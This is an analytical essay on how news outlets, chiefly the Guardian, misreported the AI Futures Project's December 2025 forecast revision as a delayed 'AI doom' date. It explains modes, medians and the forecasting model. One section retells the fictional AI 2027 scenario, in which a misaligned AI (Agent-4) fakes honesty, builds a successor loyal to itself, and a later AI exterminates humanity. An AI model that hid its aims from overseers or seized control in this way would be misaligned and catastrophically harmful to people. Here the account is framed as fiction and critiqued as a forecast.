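# How the press reported the AI 2027 revision in January 2026 as a delayed doomsday

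## What AI 2027 described and what the December 2025 update changed

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, had pushed back the date at which AI might destroy humanity. The Guardian's headline of 6 January was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists that story alongside similar ones in The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. The stories were based on a change to a computer model.

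Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a small research group that makes forecasts about AI. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027 and, in one of two endings, later kills everyone. At the end of December 2025 it published a new forecasting model with later arrival dates for several AI abilities. The headlines combined the model's later dates with the scenario's extinction ending.

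### The scenario and its two endings

*AI 2027*, published online on 3 April 2025, describes the following several years as if they had already happened, mostly month by month. Kokotajlo was the lead author, and his co-authors were Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the material in a livelier style. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, and many of the dates that newspapers later attributed to Kokotajlo came from Lifland's numbers.

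The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and an invented Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain focuses early on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 lets the company improve its algorithms 50% faster than without AI. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals a copy the next month. Agent-3 follows in March 2027. It is a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do the job of the best human coder on AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times human speed. Even so, its algorithms improve only four times as fast as without AI, because extra coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research become the bottleneck.

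The next system, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, a milestone *AI 2027* dates to August 2027. Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks and the appearance of honesty, and it ended up with different aims from the ones OpenBrain specified. The safety team collects only circumstantial evidence of this. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

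AI 2027 has two endings, which split at the committee's vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and by December 2027 OpenBrain has artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the scenario defines as AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Agent-5 spends 2028 as a trusted adviser to the American government and manager of a booming economy. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which inherits the aims of the two AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, two and a half years after ASI, Consensus-1 finds that people are in the way of its factories and solar panels, so it releases biological weapons in major cities and sends drones after the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in control.

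AI 2027 places human extinction in 2030, about two and a half years after superintelligence, and only in one ending. In 2027, people lose control of events. The race ending describes December 2027 as "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future, and a hurried reader could easily mistake that for a doomsday in 2027.

The authors wrote the extinction ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and added the other branch afterwards because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They recommended neither as a plan, although they said that the committee's "slowdown" choice was better than its "race" choice. A newspaper could accurately report that they took extinction seriously. Attaching a date to it is harder, because the date depends on which kind of forecast is meant.

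### Most likely year, median and median inputs

Lifland said in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. By publication, the authors' medians were somewhat later than the story's timeline, and 2027 was their mode.

The mode, or modal year, is the single year a forecaster thinks most likely. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the event has happened. An invented example shows how the two come apart. Suppose a forecaster gives some AI milestone these chances of arriving in each year:

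| Year | Chance of arriving in that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 12% | 17% |
| 2027 | 23% | 40% |
| 2028 | 15% | 55% |
| Later | 45%, spread thinly over many years | |

The mode is 2027, which has a 23% chance, higher than any other single year. But the forecaster gives only a 40% chance that the milestone will have arrived by the end of 2027, so she thinks it more likely than not that the year will end without it. The total passes 50% about two-thirds of the way through 2028, which puts the median in that year. A reader who hears "2027" one month and "2028" the next might conclude that the forecaster has changed her mind, even though the first is the mode and the second is the median of the same forecast.

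Computer models produce a third kind of date. The inputs to a model of AI progress, such as how fast computing power will grow, are uncertain, so the modeller gives each one a range. The modeller can then run the model thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges and take the median of the resulting dates. A quicker method is to set every input to its own median and run the model once. The authors call the result the arrival date with median parameters, or the median-parameter date for short.

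The two methods can give different dates. Suppose a milestone needs two ingredients, each with an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2030. A single run with both inputs at their medians gives 2030. But in the full set of runs, both ingredients are ready by 2030 only a quarter of the time, so the median result is later.

Finally, the authors adjust their model's output by judgement to account for whatever they think the model leaves out. They call the result an all-things-considered forecast.

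### How the December 2025 model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) announced and explained a new model that replaced the ones the group had published alongside the scenario. The new model starts from measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures how long coding tasks take a skilled person, then works out the length of task that a given AI can complete with a set reliability, usually 50% or 80%. That length is the AI's time horizon. According to *AI 2027*, time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

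The simplest forecast extends this line until it reaches a horizon long enough to count as full automation of coding. The date depends heavily on the slope. For example, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year, around 2,000 hours, requires eleven doublings, which would take 44 months at four months per doubling or 77 months at seven. Nobody knows whether a working year is the right threshold. In the December post, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether the horizon would have to reach a hundred years.

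The model then adjusts this trend in several ways. Growth in computing power, research staff and data may slow as companies run into limits on chips, money or energy, which pushes the date later. AI that helps with AI research speeds up further progress, which pulls the date earlier. The doublings may also get quicker as horizons lengthen, a pattern the authors call superexponential growth. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the eleven doublings above would take about 27 months instead of 44, and the horizon would become infinite after 40. The authors think something like this has to happen eventually. If AI will one day outperform people at tasks of every length, steady doubling would not be enough, because the horizon would always remain finite.

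The forecast depends heavily on that last choice, whether doublings get easier. Partly out of unease about it, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offered an alternative with 8 adjustable inputs in place of the AI Futures Model's 33. According to that research note, this one setting could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo ran a similar test. With a steady doubling time and his other inputs unchanged, his date moved five years, to 2034. With a steady doubling time of about four months, the recent pace, it was 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote that only some of their inputs rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

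From there the calculation runs through three stages, and the group repeats it many times with different inputs to get a spread of dates.

The first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's entire coding staff. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the same milestone as the point at which the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

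In the second stage, AI acquires what the authors call research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The stage ends when an AI matches the best human researcher and makes human researchers unnecessary.

The third stage covers what happens once AI research no longer needs people. Its milestones include AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the authors call TED-AI and use as their measure of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The last milestone is superintelligence, which the model defines more exactly than the scenario did. The AI must be ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

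The speed of this last stage varies enormously between simulations. In some, AI goes from matching the best researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration dies out and further progress has to wait for more computing power. The new model is also slower here than the old one. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if better research taste were the only thing driving it, though the doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations. Kokotajlo did not trust the model very much on the date of the automated coder, and he trusted it less on this stage.

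### Where the five years came from

To compare the new model with the old, the AI Futures Project used a milestone that both could produce, the superhuman coder of the scenario. This is a more demanding standard than the automated coder. It requires as much output as a project would get if all its programmers were as good as its best one, worked thirty times as fast, and existed in thirty copies each. The comparison used Lifland's inputs, and the dates are median-parameter dates:

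| Model | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| April 2025 model, doublings getting faster | January 2027 |
| April 2025 model, steady doublings | September 2028 |
| December 2025 model | December 2031 |

The difference is between three and a quarter and five years. The authors focused on the five-year figure because the doublings also get faster under Lifland's median inputs for the new model. They broke it down roughly as follows.

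- **About two years: AI gives less help to research before coding is fully automated.** The old model had assumed, without its authors noticing, that software research never gets harder. If AI doubled the research effort for good, software would improve twice as fast for good. The new model allows for diminishing returns. It also assumes smaller speed-ups from half-finished automation. Under the old rule, if a superhuman coder would eventually make research four times as fast, AI halfway to that level would already have doubled it. About half of the change in those in-between speed-ups came from fixing a bug.
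- **About one year: new estimates for other inputs,** mostly those that govern the growth of time horizons. Within this, 0.6 years came from horizons at 80% reliability having grown more slowly than Lifland's inputs had implied. The authors noted that this left out the good result of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 50% reliability.
- **About one year: slower expected growth** in the computing power and the human workforce of the leading AI company.
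- **About one year: the computing power that experiments use up.** The old model had treated research labour as the only input to better software.

Only 0.6 years of the five-year shift clearly comes from AI progressing more slowly than expected. The year for computing power and staff is harder to classify because it reflects a changed view of future growth. Most of the rest comes from corrections to the model, which the authors wrote had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had. A reporter could still find support for a story about slow progress. Kokotajlo had posted in November 2025, a month before the new model came out, that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. That was true, but the slower progress accounts for only a small part of the five years.

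### Whose dates

The December post gives separate forecasts from Lifland and Kokotajlo, not a single new date. They put their own estimates into the same model, got different answers, and then adjusted those answers differently.

With Lifland's inputs, the model's median date for the automated coder was late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had made the same kind of correction in April 2025 and was later glad he had. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

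The model gave 2029 with Kokotajlo's inputs, but two copies of the announcement differ on what he did with that figure. In the copy on the forum LessWrong, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he adds a year and arrives at 2030. In the copy on the group's own newsletter, he keeps the model's median and only widens the uncertainty on both sides. In both, he acknowledges that the model, to which he mostly deferred, clashed with his intuition that the next few years would bring "basically the same sequence of events" as the scenario, perhaps a year or two later.

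Kokotajlo and Lifland differed more on AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, as of January 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035.

In early January, the model's website, aifuturesmodel.com, displayed results from Lifland's median inputs by default, with a note in the top left corner identifying them as his. Kokotajlo was the better known of the two and the scenario's lead author, so a reporter who took the date from the site and the name from the scenario would credit Kokotajlo with a forecast that was not his. After the articles appeared, the group switched the default to Kokotajlo's inputs. By then the authors had also corrected an error in the comparison between the old and new models, which slightly shifted the new superhuman-coder dates. They made the correction on 8 January, two days after the Guardian's report.

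Neither man's version of the model contains a date for human extinction. Its milestones run from the automated coder to superintelligence, and its inputs cover computing power, research staff and the rate at which ideas get harder to find. It does not model whether a superintelligent AI would share human aims or how a government committee would vote on keeping it switched on, which are the things that decide whether anyone survives in the scenario. A later date for superintelligence does make a story like the race ending start later, so in a loose sense it also delays the extinction. But the scenario's mid-2030 date for the massacre depends on a chain of invented events after December 2027, including an arms build-up and a treaty, and the December update did not recalculate any of them.

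## What the authors had said about 2027 before the headlines

In November 2025, Kokotajlo posted that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. In the same post he wrote, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published." Newspapers later used the post as evidence that he had retreated from 2027. If his recollection is right, his median was already later than 2027 in April 2025, and measuring from 2027 exaggerates how far he moved. He had a reason to remember it that way, since people were making fun of the forecast at the time. But he and his co-authors had written down many of their dates well before November, so his recollection can be checked against them.

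### The forecasts during the writing

The AI Futures Project later compiled a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI. These entries cover the period from the first draft to the November post:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft begins) | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | no entry |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
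| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, which is why the group first chose that year for the scenario. In February 2025 he announced he had moved to 2028. His main reason was an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, had been developing for the research published alongside the scenario. They estimated when AI would master existing tests of research engineering, then added time for closing the gaps between those tests and real work. Kokotajlo suspected he found this convincing partly because pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had seemed to be yielding smaller gains.

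Lifland's median moved in the opposite direction, coming forward by seven years while the group worked on the scenario, but it never reached 2027. The two versions of the group's April model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman coder, a milestone short of AGI. Lifland had helped to build the model, but after allowing for its mistakes he put his own median for that milestone at 2030, and for AGI a year later.

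The group compiled this history in January 2026, after the newspaper stories, when it had a strong incentive to show that its medians had been later than 2027. Most of Kokotajlo's entries link to statements he made at the time, but Lifland's entry for April 2025 has no such link.

Outsiders who followed Kokotajlo closely also noticed the February change. By 10 April 2025, users of the prediction market Manifold were discussing *2025 SOTA LLM releases cause Kokotajlo to increase AGI timeline estimate?* (2025), a question about whether new AI models would lead him to expect AGI later. Two of them pointed out that he had already changed his forecast around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and one remembered the change as being from 2027 to 2028.

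### The first footnote

*AI 2027* introduced its story on the scenario's website as a "best guess" about the impact of superhuman AI. In the first footnote, attached to that sentence, the authors wrote that "our median AGI arrival date is somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the story showed "something like our mode". The original wording survives in a copy that lacks the note they added in November 2025.

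That copy is undated, but other evidence shows that the footnote was there early. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, mentioned it in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* on 9 April 2025, six days after the forecast came out. Kokotajlo quoted it in full in an online discussion in June, and the wording was the same. The authors had therefore made the distinction before the forecast began to look too early.

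The footnote, though, contains no years or names, and "somewhat longer" covered both Kokotajlo's one extra year and Lifland's four. Readers also had to know what a mode was. For more detail, the authors referred them to their timelines forecast, a separate technical document. It gave medians from Lifland and Jurkovic because they had written it. When Kokotajlo brought up the footnote in June, he first spoke as if it settled the matter, then conceded that, as far as he could remember, it did not give his own median of 2028.

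Other passages on the site could easily leave the opposite impression. Just before the January 2027 chapter, *AI 2027* has a box about uncertainty, which describes AI going, over the course of 2027, from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. The authors call this "roughly our median guess". They add that it could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, which only makes sense if the guess is about how long the change takes, not the year it starts. Someone reading quickly would see "median" next to 2027 and have no reason to go back to the footnote.

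The PDF edition of *AI 2027* lacked even that footnote in its introduction, at least in a copy from July 2025. There the authors warned that "much of this is guesswork" and called it strikingly plausible that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. That claim is looser than the title's and gives a later date, but readers could not tell from it whether the authors expected the events in 2027.

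### The launch post and the New York Times

Alexander was much more direct on his own blog, Astral Codex Ten, where he announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". After summarising the plot, he asked whether the team really thought things would move that fast and answered, "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research, had moved from 2027 to 2028 since the project began. Other team members, including Alexander, had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s and expected automation to spread more slowly. He 
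referred to "our 3-5 year timeline", which from April 2025 means 2028 to 2030.

Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that quickly. Kokotajlo later put his own chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 40%. The two figures are compatible if Alexander was giving a rough figure for the whole team, most of whom expected a slower course than Kokotajlo did, or if he meant the whole sequence of events and not only the arrival of AGI. Either way, anyone who read the post to the end would have known that the lead author's median was 2028 and that the scenario was at the fast end of what the group expected.

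Kokotajlo gave the same date to a much larger audience in May 2025, when the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed him. He said that the future was very hard to predict and that his current guess would "probably be more like 2028 instead of 2027". Douthat joked about the extra year of human civilisation. Kokotajlo then described what the scenario "predicts", using its original dates. He also recalled explaining the difference between his mode and his median to Kevin Roose, a Times technology columnist, and said he had not expected people to make so much of it.

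Even specialists got the timing of Kokotajlo's change in forecast wrong. In June 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who summarises AI news at length, wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028 because of events since publication. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that he had made the change before publication, but too late to rewrite the whole story. The order matters because Mowshowitz's version implied that the authors had published their expected date and then begun to abandon it within weeks.

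### The November post

The argument reached many more people in November. A chart circulating on X showed AI progress running below the curve the scenario implied, and on 20 November Kokotajlo agreed that things were going somewhat slower. According to a user on the Manifold page, he was responding in particular to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a new OpenAI coding model. He added that the group's timelines, already longer than 2027 at publication, were "a bit longer still", and that he now said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

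The first half of that fits the record better than the second. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to about 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. "A bit" understates a two-year change in seven months, and a four-year change even more. Counting from November, Kokotajlo's expected wait had roughly doubled and Lifland's had nearly doubled. People who read the post as an admission that the forecast had slipped were right about that.

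Many of them went further and mocked it as an admission that the 2027 forecast had failed. Kokotajlo replied in a thread that his median had been 2027 when he started writing and 2028 when he finished, and that he had put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 40%. The two dates match what he and Alexander had written in the spring. Neither side was being absurd, because a 40% chance was a startling claim but not a prediction that AGI would arrive by then.

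On 22 November the authors added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027* "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat longer. The first footnote already had nearly the same content. Seven and a half months after most of the publicity, the authors put it in the main text, explained "modal" and linked to their latest forecasts.

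### A year in the title

By then people were disputing the title as much as the forecast. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised predictions of imminent AGI, both argued that people would naturally treat a year in a title as a prediction. Neither shared the authors' general outlook. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, shares their fear that superintelligence could kill everyone, but his criticism was harsher. He wrote that when he first saw the title he thought the group was "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for short-term gains, while "pretending to be a prophet", and that this would partly harm others trying to warn about AI.

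The authors' own words considerably strengthen this objection. AI 2027 opens with "We predict" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", and the authors said they were risking being wrong so that people could judge years later who had been right. Having invited that test, they could hardly expect everyone to exempt the most conspicuous number, 2027. Even sympathetic readers did not always take the title as the name of a story. One commenter, explaining why it was better than an alternative, paraphrased it as "I think something big will happen with AI in 2027".

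In April, within a week of the launch, MIRI published Harms's prediction that readers would look back on AI 2027 and call it too fast. He thought that nobody connected with the project expected things to go as fast as the story. The authors had repeatedly asked what was most likely to happen next, and at each step the most likely thing is that nothing goes badly wrong. Over several years, though, something probably will, such as a war over Taiwan or a harsh new law. Lucky breaks can speed AI up, but in his view by less than a disaster can slow it down. So the most plausible single story ends up faster than the median one, which he put at around 2030 or 2031. He wished the authors had made this point more visibly than in places like the first footnote.

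Kokotajlo said he saw AI 2027 as the sequel he had promised to "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he wrote in 2021 that had held up well. In an internal survey about the title, his first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", followed by "Crunchtime 2027" and "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussion had persuaded him that the title should be short and have "27" in it. In hindsight he thought that only his third choice would have been better, though its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, also included the year. He told Yudkowsky that the group would probably have picked another name if Yudkowsky had complained beforehand, and Yudkowsky noted his own silence as a possible error.

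Others defended the title. One argued that people who really believe AGI may be that close should say so loudly, so that the public can take the danger seriously and hold them accountable if they are wrong. Another doubted that the title would matter much, because nobody would hold it against the authors if AI had visibly changed the world by the end of 2027, and if it had not, calling it "AI 2029" would not have spared them criticism.

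The group considered delaying everything in the story by a year when Kokotajlo's median changed. He said that this would have taken a lot of extra time without changing any of the implications, and that they would have done it if their research had made 2027 look implausible. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year "and because it would be annoying to change". These are reasonable grounds for keeping the story's dates, since very little in the plot depends on whether a superhuman coder appears in one March or the next, but they are weaker grounds for keeping the title, because the group could have removed the year from it without changing any dates in the story.

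Because the date stayed the same, the story now matched Kokotajlo's mode and no longer his median. Lifland was still relaxed about the distinction in August 2026, when he told AXRP that the authors had tried to write what they thought most likely on the big questions, and that one could debate whether, for timelines, this meant "the median or the mode or whatever". That may be good enough for writing a scenario, but it is much less satisfactory once other people start subtracting one date from another.

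Kokotajlo was reluctant to rename the scenario. When a commenter suggested "If AI was 2027", he replied that this seemed to have major drawbacks as a way to draw attention to something the group had been saying since the beginning, though he conceded that they might have to "suck it up and do it". He preferred to publish more scenarios with different dates, and mentioned one called "AI 2032", based on Lifland's median.

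### What a reader could have known

Kokotajlo's statement is true of every author whose view is on record. His own median was about a year later than 2027, Lifland's was about four years later, and Alexander's was later by an unstated amount. These documents contain no individual figures for Larsen and Dean, but Alexander's description of the team's later medians includes them. The one narrow exception is the version of the April model that put the superhuman coder in 2027.

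How easy this was to find depended on where people looked. Alexander put it in the subtitle of his blog post, and Kokotajlo told Douthat's audience himself. Visitors to the scenario's website, which was what most people shared, had to open a footnote that gave no year, then look in a technical supplement that did not include Kokotajlo's figure either. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in January 2026 that it had not reported its old medians "very prominently".

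The mistake was not confined to hostile or hurried readers. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that treats AI as one of the world's most pressing problems, makes a podcast for an audience that knows the subject well, and a summary of one episode also gave 2027 as Kokotajlo's median when AI 2027 was published.

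## The Guardian report of 6 January 2026

Aisha Down, who wrote the Guardian's article, described 2027 more accurately than that podcast summary did. She wrote that the year had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected things to take longer. But this comes in the sixth paragraph, after three mentions of the destruction of humanity.

### The headline and the opening

The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Irish Examiner also ran the full text, under the same headline without the word "Leading". "Possible" means that the destruction may not happen, but "delays timeline" implies that Kokotajlo had forecast when AI would destroy humanity and had now picked a later date. In April 2025 he had published a story with two endings, in one of which AI destroys humanity in mid-2030. In December he published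 no date for the destruction.

Down's first sentence has the same problem where it says Kokotajlo "has rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The second half of the sentence is a fair summary of the December update: he now thinks AI will take longer to code autonomously and so to speed up its own development towards superintelligence. Down misleads by joining the two halves with "saying", as if a later date for automated coding were a later date for doom. That is a small step for someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly certain to kill everyone, but it ignores everything that separates the scenario's two endings.

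The second paragraph, which the Irish Examiner also used as its standfirst (the summary under the headline), introduces AI 2027 as a scenario in which a superintelligence outfoxes world leaders and destroys humanity. This is what happens in the race ending. Down never describes the ending in which humans stay in control, and readers can infer that it exists only from a later phrase about "one possible ending". The next two paragraphs cover the scenario's reception. JD Vance, the US vice-president, seemed to refer to it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China, and Gary Marcus called it a "work of fiction".

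The report's first five paragraphs give no date for the doom that Kokotajlo has supposedly delayed. The only future year in them is the one in the scenario's name. The many people who stop reading there would naturally conclude that the old date was 2027.

### What the body of the article corrects

Down first linked 2027 to a specific prediction in her sixth paragraph, where she correctly wrote that Kokotajlo's team had named it as the year AI would achieve "fully autonomous coding". The scenario introduces its superhuman coder in March 2027, and the article's "most likely" is a good plain-English version of "mode".

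Down's statement that "some among them" had longer timelines is too weak, and would have led readers to picture a team that mostly expected 2027, with a few dissenters. Every author whose view is on record had a median later than 2027, both for AGI and for the coding milestone she was discussing. A footnote to the AI Futures Project's December post gives the two main forecasters' medians for the superhuman coder at the time of publication as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland.

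Down also defined AGI more loosely than the forecasters do, as AI capable of replacing humans at most cognitive tasks. In the December model, AGI is AI that could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The difference matters less because she gave new dates only for coding and superintelligence.

The Guardian described the extinction ending accurately. It said the AI kills humanity in mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and datacentres, and it presented this as one possible ending. Two paragraphs later, it reported that the new forecast "does not contain a guess for when AI may destroy humanity".

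That clause contradicts the headline. In the Irish Examiner's text, it is the second half of a sentence about superintelligence in the fourteenth of nineteen paragraphs. It also concerns only the new forecast, so a reader could still believe that the old one contained a guess and that Kokotajlo had withdrawn it without replacing it.

### Where the new dates came from

Down reported that AI would probably code autonomously in the "early 2030s" rather than 2027, and that the new horizon for superintelligence was 2034.

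The first of these matches Lifland's dates for coding, late 2030 to mid-2032, rather than the 2029 date the model produced with Kokotajlo's inputs.

The post made this easy to miss. In a passage on forecasting methods, the AI Futures Project wrote that its previous model had predicted superhuman-coder medians of 2027 to 2028, "while our new model predicts 2032". It did not attribute that date to anyone there, and warned only much further down that the comparison with the old model uses Lifland's estimates. So when Down wrote that "Kokotajlo and his co-authors" had revised their expectations to the early 2030s, she was following the group's own use of "our". It is harder to excuse her opening, which calls the timeline "his".

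The 2034 date is harder to trace because the text of the December post gives no such date for superintelligence. It mentions 2034 twice, as the year a different group's model reaches AGI and as Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder if time horizons grow at a steady rate. Down's figure almost certainly came from the website for the AI Futures Project's own model. The project later named the Guardian among the outlets that had presented the site's default prediction, made with Lifland's median inputs, as Kokotajlo's view.

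If so, 2034 was not quite Lifland's forecast for superintelligence either. In January 2026 his median for AGI was January 2035, which he reached by moving the model's date a year and a half earlier. With his inputs, then, half of the simulations had still not produced AGI by about the middle of 2036. The median for superintelligence has to be later still, because it is a higher bar. A date of 2034 makes sense only as the output of a single run with every input at its median, which is what the site displayed. That run appears to have given a date well before the median across simulations, and newspaper readers had no way of knowing that the two differed.

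A month after the article, METR used the same model but gave a different date, mid-2031, for superintelligence on the model's "fast" course. METR did not state whose inputs produced that date.

A fairer comparison for coding would put each man's median at publication next to his median in December:

| | Superhuman coder, April 2025 | Automated coder, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | 2029 or 2030, depending on the copy of the post |
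| Lifland's median | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Down's article | 2027 | early 2030s |

The table somewhat understates how far the two men moved, because the automated coder is the easier milestone. Still, Down's report clearly exaggerated the delay. Kokotajlo's date had slipped by a year or two, but Down took the starting year from the scenario and the finishing date from Lifland, which made the slip look like at least three years and possibly five or six.

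### The quotation

Directly after the new dates, Down quoted Kokotajlo: "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." He added that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. Down attributed the quotation to a post on X but gave no date.

Kokotajlo wrote the post on 20 November 2025, nearly six weeks before the new model came out. Down placed it after the model's dates, where it looks like his comment on them, and gave no other reason for the revision. A reader would conclude that Kokotajlo had watched AI progress for nine months, found it slow and moved his dates accordingly. He did think progress was somewhat slower, but corrections to the model accounted for far more of the change in its dates.

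The quotation also stops at a semicolon in Kokotajlo's post, leaving out his "around 2030" and his warning about uncertainty, both of which The Independent included. Cutting a quotation at a natural break is ordinary practice, and there is no sign that Down meant to hide anything. Still, the missing half was the only place where Kokotajlo gave his own date. That date was for AGI, which in the model comes after the automation of coding. If "around 2030" had appeared beneath "early 2030s" for coding and 2034 for superintelligence, an attentive reader might have realized that Kokotajlo did not hold all three views.

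The article also left out how wide Kokotajlo's forecast was. In the AI Futures Project's post, he gave a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. He added that he had some private information pointing towards shorter timelines, and that he planned to revisit his forecast within about three months and expected to move it somewhat earlier. That expectation seems worth a sentence even in a short news story about an expert delaying his forecast.

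### The three experts

Down introduced her outside experts by writing that doubts seemed to be surfacing about how close AGI was and whether the term meant anything. She placed two of the experts before the December dates and one at the end of the article.

Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management and helped write the International AI Safety Report, gave the most direct support to a story about slowing progress. He said many other people had lengthened their timelines over the past year as they realised how "jagged" AI performance is, meaning that a system can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. For something like AI 2027 to happen, he said, AI would need many more practical skills, and "enormous inertia in the real world" would delay complete social change.

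Murray was well placed to know what other forecasters thought, but the article gives no names or figures to support his claim about them. The AI Futures Project also did not list jaggedness among the main reasons for its later dates. Kokotajlo's own view was nearly the opposite of Murray's. In the December post he called himself "very unimpressed" by the debate about the limits of current AI and joked that deep learning had hit walls only in the way that Godzilla does. He did find two limits plausible, the inability of current systems to keep learning once in use and their need for large amounts of data. He also thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow in the next year or two, so he did not entirely reject Murray's conclusion. But the Guardian article made Kokotajlo look like one more expert losing confidence in AI, a description he would probably have rejected.

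Henry Papadatos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, said the term AGI made sense when AI systems could only do narrow things such as playing chess or Go, but no longer means as much because present systems are already quite general. If anything, this suggests that AI has advanced far enough to make AGI harder to define, not that progress has been slow. The AI Futures Project had come to a similar view, and explained in a footnote to its December post that it had largely stopped using "AGI" in its own work in favour of more precisely defined milestones.

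The report ended by quoting Andrea Castagna, an AI policy researcher in Brussels, who doubted that a superintelligent computer devoted to military activity could simply be integrated into the strategic documents that officials had compiled over twenty years. "The world is a lot more complicated than that," she said. Her objection is about how fast institutions can adopt AI. The early part of AI 2027 hardly depends on this, because the AI speeds up research inside the company that built it, and no ministry has to change its procedures first.

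Castagna's doubt matters much more for the later part of the scenario, in which the American government comes to rely on Agent-5. Replying to a reader under the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo wrote that he worried less about an AI escaping than about people voluntarily handing power to AIs and discovering too late that the AIs were misaligned. If governments are slow to hand over power, that danger arrives later and there is more time to notice it. So Castagna's remark and Murray's on inertia are the only parts of the article that directly address the headline's subject, how long it might take to get from superintelligence to the destruction of humanity. Neither gave a date. Lifland thought the new model made the last stretch too slow, partly because it leaves out the automation of the wider economy.

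Down noted, however, that the leading companies still firmly aim to build AI that can do AI research. Her example was Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who three months earlier had set March 2028 as the company's "internal goal" for automating a researcher's work. Altman added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

### The case for the article

A reader who finished the article had nearly everything needed to reject its headline. Down reported that 2027 was a most likely year and referred to coding, that extinction was one ending of a scenario, and that the new forecast gave no date for extinction. She included Kokotajlo's statement that his group's timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start, which weakens her comparison with 2027 two paragraphs earlier. Editors usually write headlines, so this one may not have been hers, although "AI doom" is in her first sentence.

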